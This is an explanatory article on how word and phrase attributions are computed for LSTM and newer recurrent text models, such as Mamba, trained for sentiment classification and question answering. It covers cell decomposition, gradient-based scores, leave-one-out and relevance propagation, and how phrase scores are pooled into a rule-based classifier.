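# Recurring word patterns that neural text models rely on for sentiment and question answering

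## What does it mean for a text model to rely on a word pattern?

A neural text model takes in a piece of writing and produces an output, such as a judgement of whether a restaurant review is favourable or an answer to a question about a film. A training algorithm, rather than a person, determines the rules the model follows by adjusting a large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The resulting weights are close to unreadable, so researchers look for indirect ways to describe what a model has learned. One way is to search for word patterns, meaning sequences of words, sometimes with a placeholder in them, that the model treats the same way across many texts.

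In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) carried out such a search on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. They trained some networks to label reviews and another to answer questions about films, then gave each word an attribution, a number measuring how much it contributed to an output. For example, the phrase "not worth the money" consistently pushed the restaurant-review network towards "negative". When a question asked who wrote a film, one pattern that pushed the film network towards a name was "written by ENT", where ENT stands for any entity on the dataset's list of possible answers.

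A network relies on "not worth the money" if these words raise the probability it gives to "negative" across the reviews where they occur, not just in one. In the ideal case Murdoch and Szlam describe, a predictive phrase causes the document to get one label, and no other, whenever it occurs. Real phrases are less consistent, so in practice a claim of reliance is about the phrase's average effect. It does not imply that the weights contain a rule about money. For "written by ENT", the claim also depends on the question, since "written by" should have no effect, or make the name less likely as an answer, when the question asks who directed the film.

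### How an LSTM gets from words to an output

A network computes with numbers, so it represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Murdoch and Szlam used 300 numbers per word for restaurant reviews. Training can adjust the embeddings along with the other weights, which matters for sentiment. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, point out that embeddings built only from the contexts words appear in often fail to separate antonyms, because antonyms appear in similar contexts.

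Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the embeddings of a text of $T$ words, each of length $d_1$. The LSTM carries two vectors of length $d_2$ from word to word, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$, both starting at zero. In the notation of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, the network computes the following at word $t$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
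$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

The new hidden state then follows from the new cell state:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ are learned weights, the same at every position in the text. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector $g_t$ is the new content that could be added to the memory at word $t$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of $g_t$ is added, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory is passed to $h_t$.

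In these equations, the forget gates multiply from word to word, so an early word's contribution to the memory can fade. If a coordinate's forget gate stayed at 0.99 for 160 words, about a fifth of an early contribution would survive to the end, and at 0.9 less than a ten-millionth would. A word can therefore change the memory a great deal when the network reads it but hardly affect the output. All three gates and $g_t$ also depend on $h_{t-1}$, so what the network does with "worth" can depend on whether "not" or "well" came before it. This lets an LSTM give a phrase an effect that differs from the sum of its words' separate effects, which is why dividing the output among the words requires care.

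After the last word, a softmax function turns $h_T$ into probabilities over $C$ classes:

$$s_j = W_j h_T, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_C}}$$

Here $W_j$ is the row for class $j$ in another learned matrix, $s_j$ is a single number, the score for that class, and $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to it. If two classes score 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. This last step is ordinary logistic regression with $h_T$ as its input, so the network can only use word order earlier, while building $h_T$.

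To answer questions about films, Murdoch and Szlam used two LSTMs. The first reads the question. The second reads the article and receives the first's final hidden state along with each word embedding, so its gates can respond to the question. At each entity in the article, a softmax on the second LSTM's hidden state gives the probability that the entity is the answer, and the system returns the entity with the highest probability. The hidden state at a name depends only on the question, the name and the words before it, so "written by" can affect the probability for the name that follows, but a phrase after the name, such as "who wrote the script", cannot.

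The transformer has since largely replaced the LSTM in language processing. Its attention layers keep a record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and look them up by similarity at each step, so information about a distant word does not have to pass through a long series of gates. Recurrent models remain instructive, partly because a word's influence passes through only a few equations and can be traced to the output. Recurrence has also returned in a different form. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes modern language models as increasingly mixing recurrent layers with occasional full attention. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3.5 has three recurrent blocks for each attention block.

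*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) shows that the newer recurrent layers still have forget and input gates and a fixed-size memory, but compute those gates from the current input alone, without the LSTM's $h_{t-1}$ term. Formulas made for LSTMs therefore have to be adapted, but we can still ask how much of a word survives the later forget gates. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* reports experiments that kept either the attention record or the recurrent memory of a text and reset the other. In those experiments, the recurrent memory did not work as a store from which the model could look things up. When a hybrid model answers a question, then, its attention layers would presumably have to find the name after "written by".

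### Where the reviews and questions come from

The patterns come from two tasks, sentiment analysis and question answering, and from three datasets. How the datasets were built affects what the patterns mean.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Socher and colleagues used a parser to extract 215,154 grammatical phrases from these sentences, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The raters saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence their judgement, and they rated most short phrases neutral. These phrase labels are unusual, and they let researchers check a network's treatment of part of a sentence against a human reading of that part. Murdoch and Szlam used the two-class version, with 6,920 sentences for training and 1,821 for testing.

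Yelp polarity is much larger and cruder. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, assembled 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews from Yelp and labelled them by the reviewer's star rating. One and two stars count as negative. Their paper gives three and four stars as positive, whereas Murdoch and Szlam give four and five. The difference matters because three-star reviews are often lukewarm. The reviews average 160.1 words, and nobody labelled the phrases in them, so the network had to learn any connection between "not worth the money" and the negative class from whole reviews.

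WikiMovies consists of more than 100,000 questions about films and about 17,000 Wikipedia articles cut down to the title and opening section. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) took questions that people had written, such as one asking what films Harrison Ford starred in, replaced the names with slots to make templates, and filled the slots from a film database with some 43,000 entities. The resulting questions cover 13 types (film to writer, film to language, actor to film and so on) and are split into roughly 96,000 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. No question appears in both the training and test sets, even in different words, but the templates recur, and the openings of encyclopedia articles also tend to share common phrasings.

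In the article on *Blade Runner*, the pattern "written by ENT" finds one correct answer and misses another. The database lists both Hampton Fancher and Philip K. Dick as writers. The article's opening uses the words "written by" to credit the screenplay to Fancher and David Peoples, so the pattern finds Fancher. It misses Dick, who is mentioned as the author of the novel behind the film, because his name follows the novel's title and the word "by" alone.

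### From one prediction to a general description

An attribution explains a model's output on a single text. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call an explanation local if it describes how the model handled an individual case, and global if it describes the model's behaviour across the whole range of data. They note that a physician wants an explanation about a particular patient, while a scientist wants one about the general tendency. Most work on explanations in language processing has been local, including 46 of the 50 papers covered in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020).

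The claim that a network relies on "not worth the money" is global: it describes the network's behavior across reviews, so no single review can support it. If the phrase scores highly in one angry review, the angry words around it may have set the network's gates so that any mention of money would have counted against the restaurant. Pooling the scores from many reviews that contain the phrase shows whether they stay high as the surrounding text changes, though pooling is less straightforward than it sounds.

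*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes problems with the obvious ways of combining a word's importance scores across its occurrences. Individual scores are noisy, so summing them lets a word like "the" accumulate enough small errors to rank as important just because it is frequent. Dividing the sum by the number of occurrences favors rare words instead. For example, if each occurrence is marked as either important or unimportant, a word that appears once and is marked important scores 1.0, ahead of a word marked important in 95 of its 100 appearances. A list of "top patterns" therefore reflects how the scores were combined as well as the network.

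Pooling also loses information. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) sets global methods aside because they represent average behaviour, which is of limited value for explaining a specific prediction. Murdoch and Szlam give an example in which "gets the job done", a sensible positive phrase, occurs in a sentence that then dismisses the film as a sleepy afternoon rental. The LSTM correctly labelled the sentence negative, even though the phrase is positive on average.

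### Predicting, using and understanding

A phrase on an extracted list invites three questions, and evidence on one of them is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

Whether a phrase predicts the label depends on the data, so one can test it without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to counts of the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words. It got 4.36% of the Yelp test reviews wrong, while their LSTM got 5.26% wrong. Murdoch and colleagues later found the opposite order, with error rates of 4.6% for an LSTM and 5.7% for a phrase-counting model. The order matters less than the fact that phrase counts alone are enough to label around 95% of these reviews correctly. A list of phrases that sorts reviews well might therefore describe Yelp reviews but give us little information about the LSTM.

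Whether a network uses a word pattern is a question about cause. Finding the relevant information inside the network would not settle it, because, as Calderon and Reichart observe, a model can encode a property without using it for its prediction. They also warn that a plausible explanation can do harm if it does not reflect the model's actual process, and they argue that showing an explanation is faithful requires causal evidence, for instance from changing one thing in the text while holding the rest fixed. For example, a person would underline "not worth the money" in a bad review, which makes the phrase a plausible explanation but is not evidence that the network used it.

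*Does using a phrase amount to understanding it?* A network that uses the phrase might have stored its four words as a fixed block associated with low ratings, or it might have learned how "not" affects whatever follows. In the second case, it should also handle "not worth the detour" without having seen it before. Extracting the phrase cannot show which of these the network learned. Murdoch and colleagues discuss a similar case, "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is among the more strongly positive words in their data. Getting such phrases right requires combining words, and Sun, Yang and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that it was still unclear how neural models do this, including how they handle negation. Datasets also vary in how much they require it. Socher and colleagues accept that a few strong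 words can be enough to classify a long document, but argue that a model that ignores word order must fail on the harder negations in single sentences. High accuracy on Yelp is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than high accuracy on the Treebank.

A model can answer questions about a film's language correctly for what looks like the wrong reason. For these questions, the patterns that Murdoch and Szlam extracted include "is a 2014 french" and single adjectives such as "danish" and "bengali". In the opening of an encyclopedia article, an adjective in that position usually gives the film's country of origin. It often matches the language too, because the same word can name both. The dataset's construction does not rule out this confusion. Miller and colleagues kept a database fact if its entities also appeared in the Wikipedia articles, which ensures that the word "French" appears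 but not that the article says what language the characters speak. The pattern would not identify the language of a film introduced as Belgian, because no language is called Belgian.

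## How is a recurrent network's output divided among the words it read?

An LSTM computes its score for a class through a long chain of sums, products and squashing functions, and we can reasonably divide that score among the words in more than one way. Suppose a review contains two complaints, either of which alone would have led the network to label it negative. We could split the credit evenly, give most of it to the first complaint, or give little to either because removing one changes almost nothing. Published methods include all three approaches. The choice matters for finding phrases like "not worth the money", because the search for phrases starts from the word scores.

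### The cell-difference score

Murdoch and Szlam start from the score for class $j$, which is $s_j = W_j h_T$ with $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. The cell state begins at zero, so $\tanh(c_T)$ equals the sum of all the changes it went through along the way:

$$\tanh(c_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})\big)$$

Each term is the change that occurred when the network read word $t$. Multiplying the term by the output gate and the class weights, and then exponentiating, gives the word's cell-difference score for class $j$:

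$$\beta_{j,t} = \exp\Big(W_j\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1}))\big)\Big), \qquad e^{s_j} = \beta_{j,1}\,\beta_{j,2}\cdots\beta_{j,T}$$

A word with a score of 1 leaves $e^{s_j}$ unchanged, a word with 1.5 raises it by half, and a word with 0.5 halves it. The product of the scores over all words equals $e^{s_j}$ exactly, but $e^{s_j}$ is only the numerator of the softmax. With two classes, the ratio of their probabilities is the product of the ratios $\beta_{1,t}/\beta_{2,t}$, so a word that scores 1.5 for "negative" still favours "positive" if it scores 2 there.

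This score measures how much the network's memory changed when it read the word, but doesn't account for whether the later forget gates kept any of that change. Murdoch and Szlam found that it produced many false positives.

### Cell decomposition

Cell decomposition looks instead at what is left of each word's contribution at the end of the text. Substituting the update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ into itself again and again gives

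$$c_T = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_T, \qquad e_t = f_{t+1} \odot f_{t+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_T \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $i_t \odot g_t$ is what word $t$ added to the memory, and $e_t$ is the part of it that survives every later forget gate. The score has the same form as before, with running totals of these surviving parts in place of the successive cell states:

$$\gamma_{j,t} = \exp\Big(W_j\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_t) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{t-1}))\big)\Big)$$

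The factors again multiply to exactly $e^{s_j}$. The running total $e_1 + \dots + e_t$ is $c_t$ times the product of all the forget gates after word $t$, so the score can be calculated from values the network has already computed.

An example LSTM with one memory coordinate that reads three words shows the difference. Its output gate and class weight are both 1, so the class score is $\tanh(c_3)$. The words add 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 to the memory. The forget gate is 0.9 at word 2 and 0.2 at word 3.

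| Word | Adds | Forget gate | Cell state afterwards | Cell-difference score | Surviving part | Cell decomposition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 1.94 | 0.144 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.020 | 1.02 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.336 | 0.37 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Product | | | | 0.72 | | 0.72 |

Word 1 scores 1.94 by cell difference, which makes it look like strong evidence for the class. But word 3's forget gate keeps only a fifth of the memory, and just 0.144 of word 1's original 0.8 survives to the end, so its cell decomposition score is 1.15. We can check this by setting word 1's contribution to zero and leaving the gates alone. The final cell state becomes −0.48 instead of −0.336, so word 1 had multiplied $e^{s_j}$ by about 1.13.

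Murdoch and Szlam show the same contrast in a trained network. For a question about the actors in *West Is West*, they scored the words in the film's article. Cell decomposition picked out "it stars" and the name Aqib Khan, and gave the vast majority of words a score of 1. The cell-difference scores varied widely from word to word and were hard to interpret. Murdoch and Szlam chose this one article by hand, but they report that it fits what they saw elsewhere.

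### What the two scores leave out

In the example, word 3 clears most of the memory and writes −0.5. Its cell-difference score of 0.37 reflects both effects. Its cell decomposition score of 0.61 reflects only the writing, while the clearing moves the scores of earlier words closer to 1. If a network used "but" only to clear its memory, "but" would get a cell decomposition score of 1 for every class, the same as an irrelevant word, even though deleting it might reverse the label. Cell decomposition thus avoids crediting words that the network forgot, but it can miss the words that caused the forgetting.

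The scores also depend on reading order, because $\tanh$ flattens out. Suppose two words each leave a surviving part of 0.9. The first raises $\tanh$ from 0 to 0.72, and the second raises it from 0.72 to 0.95, so their cell decomposition scores are 2.05 and 1.26. Both words contributed equally to the memory, so their scores differ only because one came earlier.

Both scores treat the final output gate as fixed, although it depends on the last word and multiplies every word's term. If the last word nearly closes the gate, every word's score moves towards 1, but the scores don't attribute this change to the last word.

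Neither score includes a word's effect on later gates and content. If "worth" pushes the memory towards "negative" only because "not" came before it, the push is still counted as the contribution of "worth". This is less of a problem when scoring the whole phrase "not worth", because multiplying the two words' scores includes both effects in the total. It is a problem when the influence comes from outside the phrase, and Murdoch and colleagues later designed contextual decomposition to separate a phrase's own effect from effects that involve other words.

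### Scores from gradients

Methods that work on any differentiable network avoid these formulas altogether. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would move if a word's embedding changed slightly. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, use its squared length as the word's score, and compare it with a variant called gradient times input:

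$$R_t^{\text{grad}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad R_t^{\text{grad}\times\text{input}} = \left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} x_t$$

The plain gradient method scores each word by the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative, so the score cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) ranked the words of 2,210 film-review sentences by their gradient scores for the class "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

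Gradient times input does have a sign. Its rationale comes from linear models, where a feature's contribution is exactly its coefficient times its value. But an LSTM is not linear, and a gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. The gates and $\tanh$ functions of an LSTM flatten out in a similar way.

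Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. For a network whose output is $F$, a word's score is

$$R_t = (x_t - x'_t)^{\top} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. The researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

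The baseline defines what it means for a word to be absent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and has an output near zero, and for text they use embeddings of all zeros. They concede that no real text has such embeddings, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a word with no importance would naturally have a vector of zero. In a two-class sentiment network, however, a neutral baseline gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 rather than zero, so if a review scores 0.97, only 0.47 is divided among its words. An LSTM's output for a string of zero vectors may not be neutral either, since its learned biases still drive the gates and add content to the memory.

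Axioms also can't fully determine how to divide credit. Sundararajan and colleagues test a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, moving the inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit for the output of 1. A method based on the Shapley value, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. Cell decomposition resembles the Shapley method but uses only the order of reading, which is why the earlier of two equal words received more credit.

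### Leaving a word out

Another approach is to erase a word and run the network again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with sentiment networks, including LSTMs. Let $S = -\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and let $S_{\neg t}$ be the same quantity without word $t$. Their importance score is the relative change:

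$$I_t = \frac{S_{\neg t} - S}{S}$$

The paper prints the numerator in the opposite order, but only the order used here fits its results, in which words that help the network score above zero. The paper ranks each word by its average score over the test examples that contain it. "Masterpiece" came first for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, with a score of 104. Scores this large arise partly because the formula divides by $S$, which is tiny when the network is confident. A word scores about 103 if erasing it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.35, but about 2 if the drop is from 0.6 to 0.2.

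Because the score refers to the correct label, it can also reveal words that mislead a network. The word "revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative-labeled sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", meaning the bidirectional LSTM did much better without the word.

Arras and colleagues' 2019 comparison uses a simpler version, the class score of the full text minus the class score with the word's embedding set to zero. Both versions measure the effect of an actual change to the input, including how the gates respond to it, which makes leave-one-out the easiest of these scores to interpret. However, it understates the contribution of redundant words. With the two words that each left 0.9 in the memory, removing either one lowers $\tanh$ by just 0.23, although together they raised it by 0.95. Integrated gradients would give them about 0.47 each. A text with a word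 removed may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, in which case the score partly measures how the network responds to the gap.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the quantities that produced it. Where a value $z_b$ is a weighted sum of inputs $z_a$, each input receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

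$$R_{a \leftarrow b} = \frac{z_a w_{ab}}{z_b} R_b$$

A small constant added to the denominator keeps it away from zero. An LSTM also multiplies gates by content, and the rule above does not cover products. Arras and colleagues proposed assigning all the relevance to the content. They reasoned that the gate already determines how much of the content gets through in the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance comes back. Others have split the relevance between gate and content, either equally or in proportion to their values.

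In the three-word example, the class score is −0.324. The final cell state, −0.336, is the sum of 0.164 kept from the old memory and −0.5 from word 3. Dividing the score in the same proportions gives −0.482 to word 3 and 0.158 to the old memory. That memory was 0.72 from word 1 and 0.1 from word 2, so word 1 gets 0.139 and word 2 gets 0.019. In effect, the method divides the output in proportion to the surviving parts $e_t$ from cell decomposition, without the dependence on order.

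In a full LSTM, relevance also passes back through the content $g_t$. At "worth", $g_t$ is computed from the embedding of "worth" and the previous hidden state, so the rule for sums passes some of the relevance to that hidden state and on to "not". "Not" can then get credit for changing what the network writes at "worth", which cell decomposition does not allow, but it still gets none for changing the gates.

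### What the scores cost and whether they add up

The table below applies every method to the three-word example, whose output is −0.324. The amounts 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 serve as the inputs, the baseline is zero, and the gates stay fixed. Murdoch and Szlam's scores are shown as logarithms so that they add instead of multiplying.

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum | Work for a text of $T$ words |
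|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell difference (log) | 0.664 | 0.011 | −0.999 | −0.324 | 1 forward pass |
| Cell decomposition (log) | 0.143 | 0.020 | −0.486 | −0.324 | 1 forward pass |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0.129 | 0.018 | −0.448 | −0.301 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | 0.122 | 0.018 | −0.486 | −0.346 | $T + 1$ forward passes |
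| Integrated gradients | 0.139 | 0.019 | −0.482 | −0.324 | usually 20–300 forward and backward passes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.139 | 0.019 | −0.482 | −0.324 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

With the gates fixed, most of the methods nearly agree. The exceptions are the plain gradient, which ranks word 2 above word 1 because it ignores how much each word added to the memory, and cell difference, which counts the clearing of the memory against word 3. When the other methods disagree sharply about a real LSTM, the gates are a likely reason. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients let the gates change with the words, while cell decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation hold them fixed.

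The cell-difference scores add up exactly to the final output, but they give word 1 far more than it contributed. A correct total shows that a method has accounted for the whole output, but it is little evidence that the individual scores are right. In a full network, Murdoch and Szlam's scores still add up exactly, as they do in the table, but those from layer-wise relevance propagation can total less than the output because the biases absorb some of the relevance. Arras and colleagues' 2017 paper includes a variant that preserves the total by dividing the bias term among the inputs.

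Computing time matters more for finding patterns than for explaining a single prediction, because finding patterns means pooling scores from a whole collection of texts. Leave-one-out would take about 90 million runs of the network on the Yelp training reviews, while cell decomposition would take one run per review.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to layer-wise relevance propagation. The method can score words differently for two networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal steps. They consider this a defect because they think credit for an output should depend only on how the output responds to the input. Murdoch and Szlam's scores must have the same property, since they depend on the cell states. Whether this counts against them depends on the question. The internal steps are irrelevant to which words would change the label, but they matter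 for explaining how this particular LSTM carried "not worth the money" to the end of the review. Researchers test separately which scores are accurate in practice, by deleting words or by training networks on tasks where they know the right attribution.

### Mamba and xLSTM

Murdoch and Szlam's networks had a single recurrent layer for each text. Current recurrent language models stack dozens, but the recurrence inside each layer is in one respect easier to take apart. Mamba, one of the best-known designs, updates its memory as follows:

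$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory and $y_t$ the output, while $A_t$ acts as a forget gate and $B_t$ as an input gate. Substituting the update into itself shows that word $t$ contributes $C_T A_T \cdots A_{t+1} B_t x_t$ to the output at word $T$. This is the surviving part $e_t$ again, with the matrices $A$ in place of the forget gates. Because there is no $\tanh$ around the sum, a word's share of the layer's output no longer depends on the order in which we add the contributions. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) uses a similar rewriting for Mamba, RWKV (another recurrent design) and various gated recurrent networks. It treats the contributions as a hidden form of attention, so that explanation methods made for transformers can be applied to these models.

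The rest of the layer is harder to divide. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) divides the output of each Mamba layer among the tokens read so far. In Mamba's original version, each layer first blends neighbouring tokens and passes the blend through a nonlinear activation function, so the result can't be split exactly into one part per token. *LaTIM* approximates the split by applying the function to each token's part separately. In a 48-layer model, the error was 0.21 per layer for the first 16 layers and 0.57 for the last 16. When Pitorro and Treviso continued training the model without the activation function, the error vanished and its translations scored about the same (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard quality measure). An exact division is therefore possible with little loss of quality, but it requires retraining the model.

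Dividing one layer's output gives scores for that layer only. To get scores for the model's final output, the divisions have to be chained through all the layers. Pitorro and Treviso compared both kinds of scores with reference word alignments on German–English translation, using the smaller of two original Mamba models. The best single-layer scores had an alignment error rate of 0.47, and the chained scores 0.67. Translation alignments are only a stand-in for what the model used, so the difference may be due as much to the reference as to the chaining.

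Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation instead. They showed why the scores from gradient times input don't add up to the output in Mamba. The main reason is that $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so each word influences the output through the gates as well as through the content, and the gradient includes both routes. Mamba also multiplies the recurrent output by another function of the same input, so gradient times input counts the relevance twice. To fix this, they treat the gates and half of that final product as constants during the backward pass. The scores then add up to the output except for the biases, and take about as much computation as gradient times input.

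Arras and colleagues made this choice for the LSTM in 2017, and it leaves the same gap, because a word that matters only because it made the model forget something gets no credit for that. Yet the choice seems to help in practice. On the film-review sentences, dropping the rule for the recurrence cut their deletion-based accuracy measure from 1.98 to 0.58, much more than dropping either of their other two main rules. More recently, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which applies relevance propagation to image models, calls the recurrence unproblematic because it is linear once its parameters are fixed.

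There is less work on xLSTM, a direct successor to the LSTM. *DKT2* (2025) describes one of xLSTM's two cell types, the mLSTM, as storing each word in a matrix as the product of a key vector and a value vector. The forget gate sets the rate of decay, and the input gate sets the rate of learning. The product of later forget gates would therefore again determine how much of a word survives. Pitorro and Treviso say their method can be applied to the mLSTM, but they tested it only on Mamba. The older LSTM rules also remain in use. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) extends relevance propagation through LSTM cells from single neurons to sets of neurons.

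Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 would also need a way to divide the output of their attention layers. *DePass* (2025) splits every hidden state in a transformer into one part per input token and carries the parts through to the end, where their scores sum to the model's output score. Combining this method with one for recurrent layers looks feasible in theory, though Pitorro and Treviso warn that hybrids might require adapted techniques.

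## How are word scores pooled into phrases, and how well do the phrases imitate the network?

Murdoch and Szlam use word scores to score a phrase everywhere it occurs, then rank phrases by their average effect. They test the ranking by using it to label new texts without the LSTM.

### From word scores to a ranked list

The procedure needs a trained LSTM and a collection of texts. It works the same way with the cell-difference score and with cell decomposition. For a network with two classes, the steps are:

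1. Run the LSTM on every text and compute each word's score for each class.
2. Collect candidate phrases of one to five words. A candidate is a string of consecutive words that each score above 1.1 for at least one class.
3. Wherever a candidate occurs, multiply the scores of its words, separately for each class.
4. Average these products over all the occurrences, again separately for each class.
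5. Divide the larger average by the smaller. The result is the phrase's score, and the class with the larger average is its label.
6. Sort the phrases from the highest score to the lowest.

If a phrase occurs $N$ times, and $P_{1,n}$ and $P_{2,n}$ are its products for the two classes at occurrence $n$, then

$$S_1 = \frac{P_{1,1} + P_{1,2} + \dots + P_{1,N}}{P_{2,1} + P_{2,2} + \dots + P_{2,N}}, \qquad S_2 = \frac{1}{S_1}, \qquad S = \max(S_1, S_2)$$

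The candidate step is meant to save computation. The Yelp training reviews contain about 90 million words, each of which can start up to five phrases, so scoring every phrase would involve some 450 million occurrences.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A review ends with "not worth the money", and the four words have these scores:

| Class | not | worth | the | money | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
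| Negative | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 3.0 |
| Positive | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

All four words score above 1.1 for "negative", so the phrase is a candidate. It occurs once more, in a review whose author had heard that the place was not worth the money but disagrees. There the products are 0.8 for "negative" and 1.2 for "positive". Averaged over both occurrences, the products are 1.9 for "negative" and 0.85 for "positive". The ratio of these averages gives the phrase a score of about 2.2 and the label "negative".

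Suppose "soggy samosa" occurs in a single review, with products of 3.0 and 0.5. Its score is 6, and it outranks "not worth the money" only because there is no second review to lower its average. Dividing by the number of occurrences creates this bias towards rare phrases. A minimum count would limit it, but Murdoch and Szlam do not state one. A phrase that occurs once in the training reviews will seldom appear in a new one, so each such phrase does little harm. But there may be a great many of them, and they rank near the top of the list.

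Two other features of the formula have similar effects. Because the scores multiply, long phrases can reach much higher scores than short ones. A word that scores 1.5 for "negative" and 0.8 for "positive" has a ratio of 1.9, while five such words in a row have a ratio of 23. Averaging the raw products also lets one extreme occurrence outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose a phrase has products of 0.8 for "negative" and 1.2 for "positive" in nine reviews, and 10 and 0.5 in a tenth. The formula labels it "negative" with a score of 1.52, although the product for "positive" is higher in nine of the ten reviews. Averaging the logarithms, a more natural choice for quantities that multiply, would label it "positive" with a score of 1.07.

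The 1.1 threshold applies to each class's score, not to the ratio between them. A word that scores 1.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative" doubles the odds of "positive" but fails the test, so no candidate can contain it. This may matter little in practice. Murdoch and colleagues later scored phrases in LSTMs trained on the same two review datasets and observed that the scores for the two classes were close to mirror images, so a word that lowers one class will usually raise the other.

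A neutral word in the middle of a phrase also breaks the run. Since "not worth the money" is on the published list, "the" must have scored above 1.1 within that phrase in at least one review. Presumably the network was still adding to its memory because of "not worth" when it processed "the".

### The first match decides the label

To label a new text, the rule-based classifier goes down the ranked list, searches the text for each phrase by plain string matching, and returns the label of the first phrase it finds. Each decision is easy to explain because it comes from a single phrase. Murdoch and Szlam also mention a practical motive, which is that running an LSTM can take a lot of computation compared with looking up strings.

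The first-match rule ignores much of the evidence. If a review has one positive phrase that scores 2.3 and five negative phrases that score 2.2 each, the classifier labels it "positive". Multiplying the scores within each class would instead favor "negative" by a factor of about 22.

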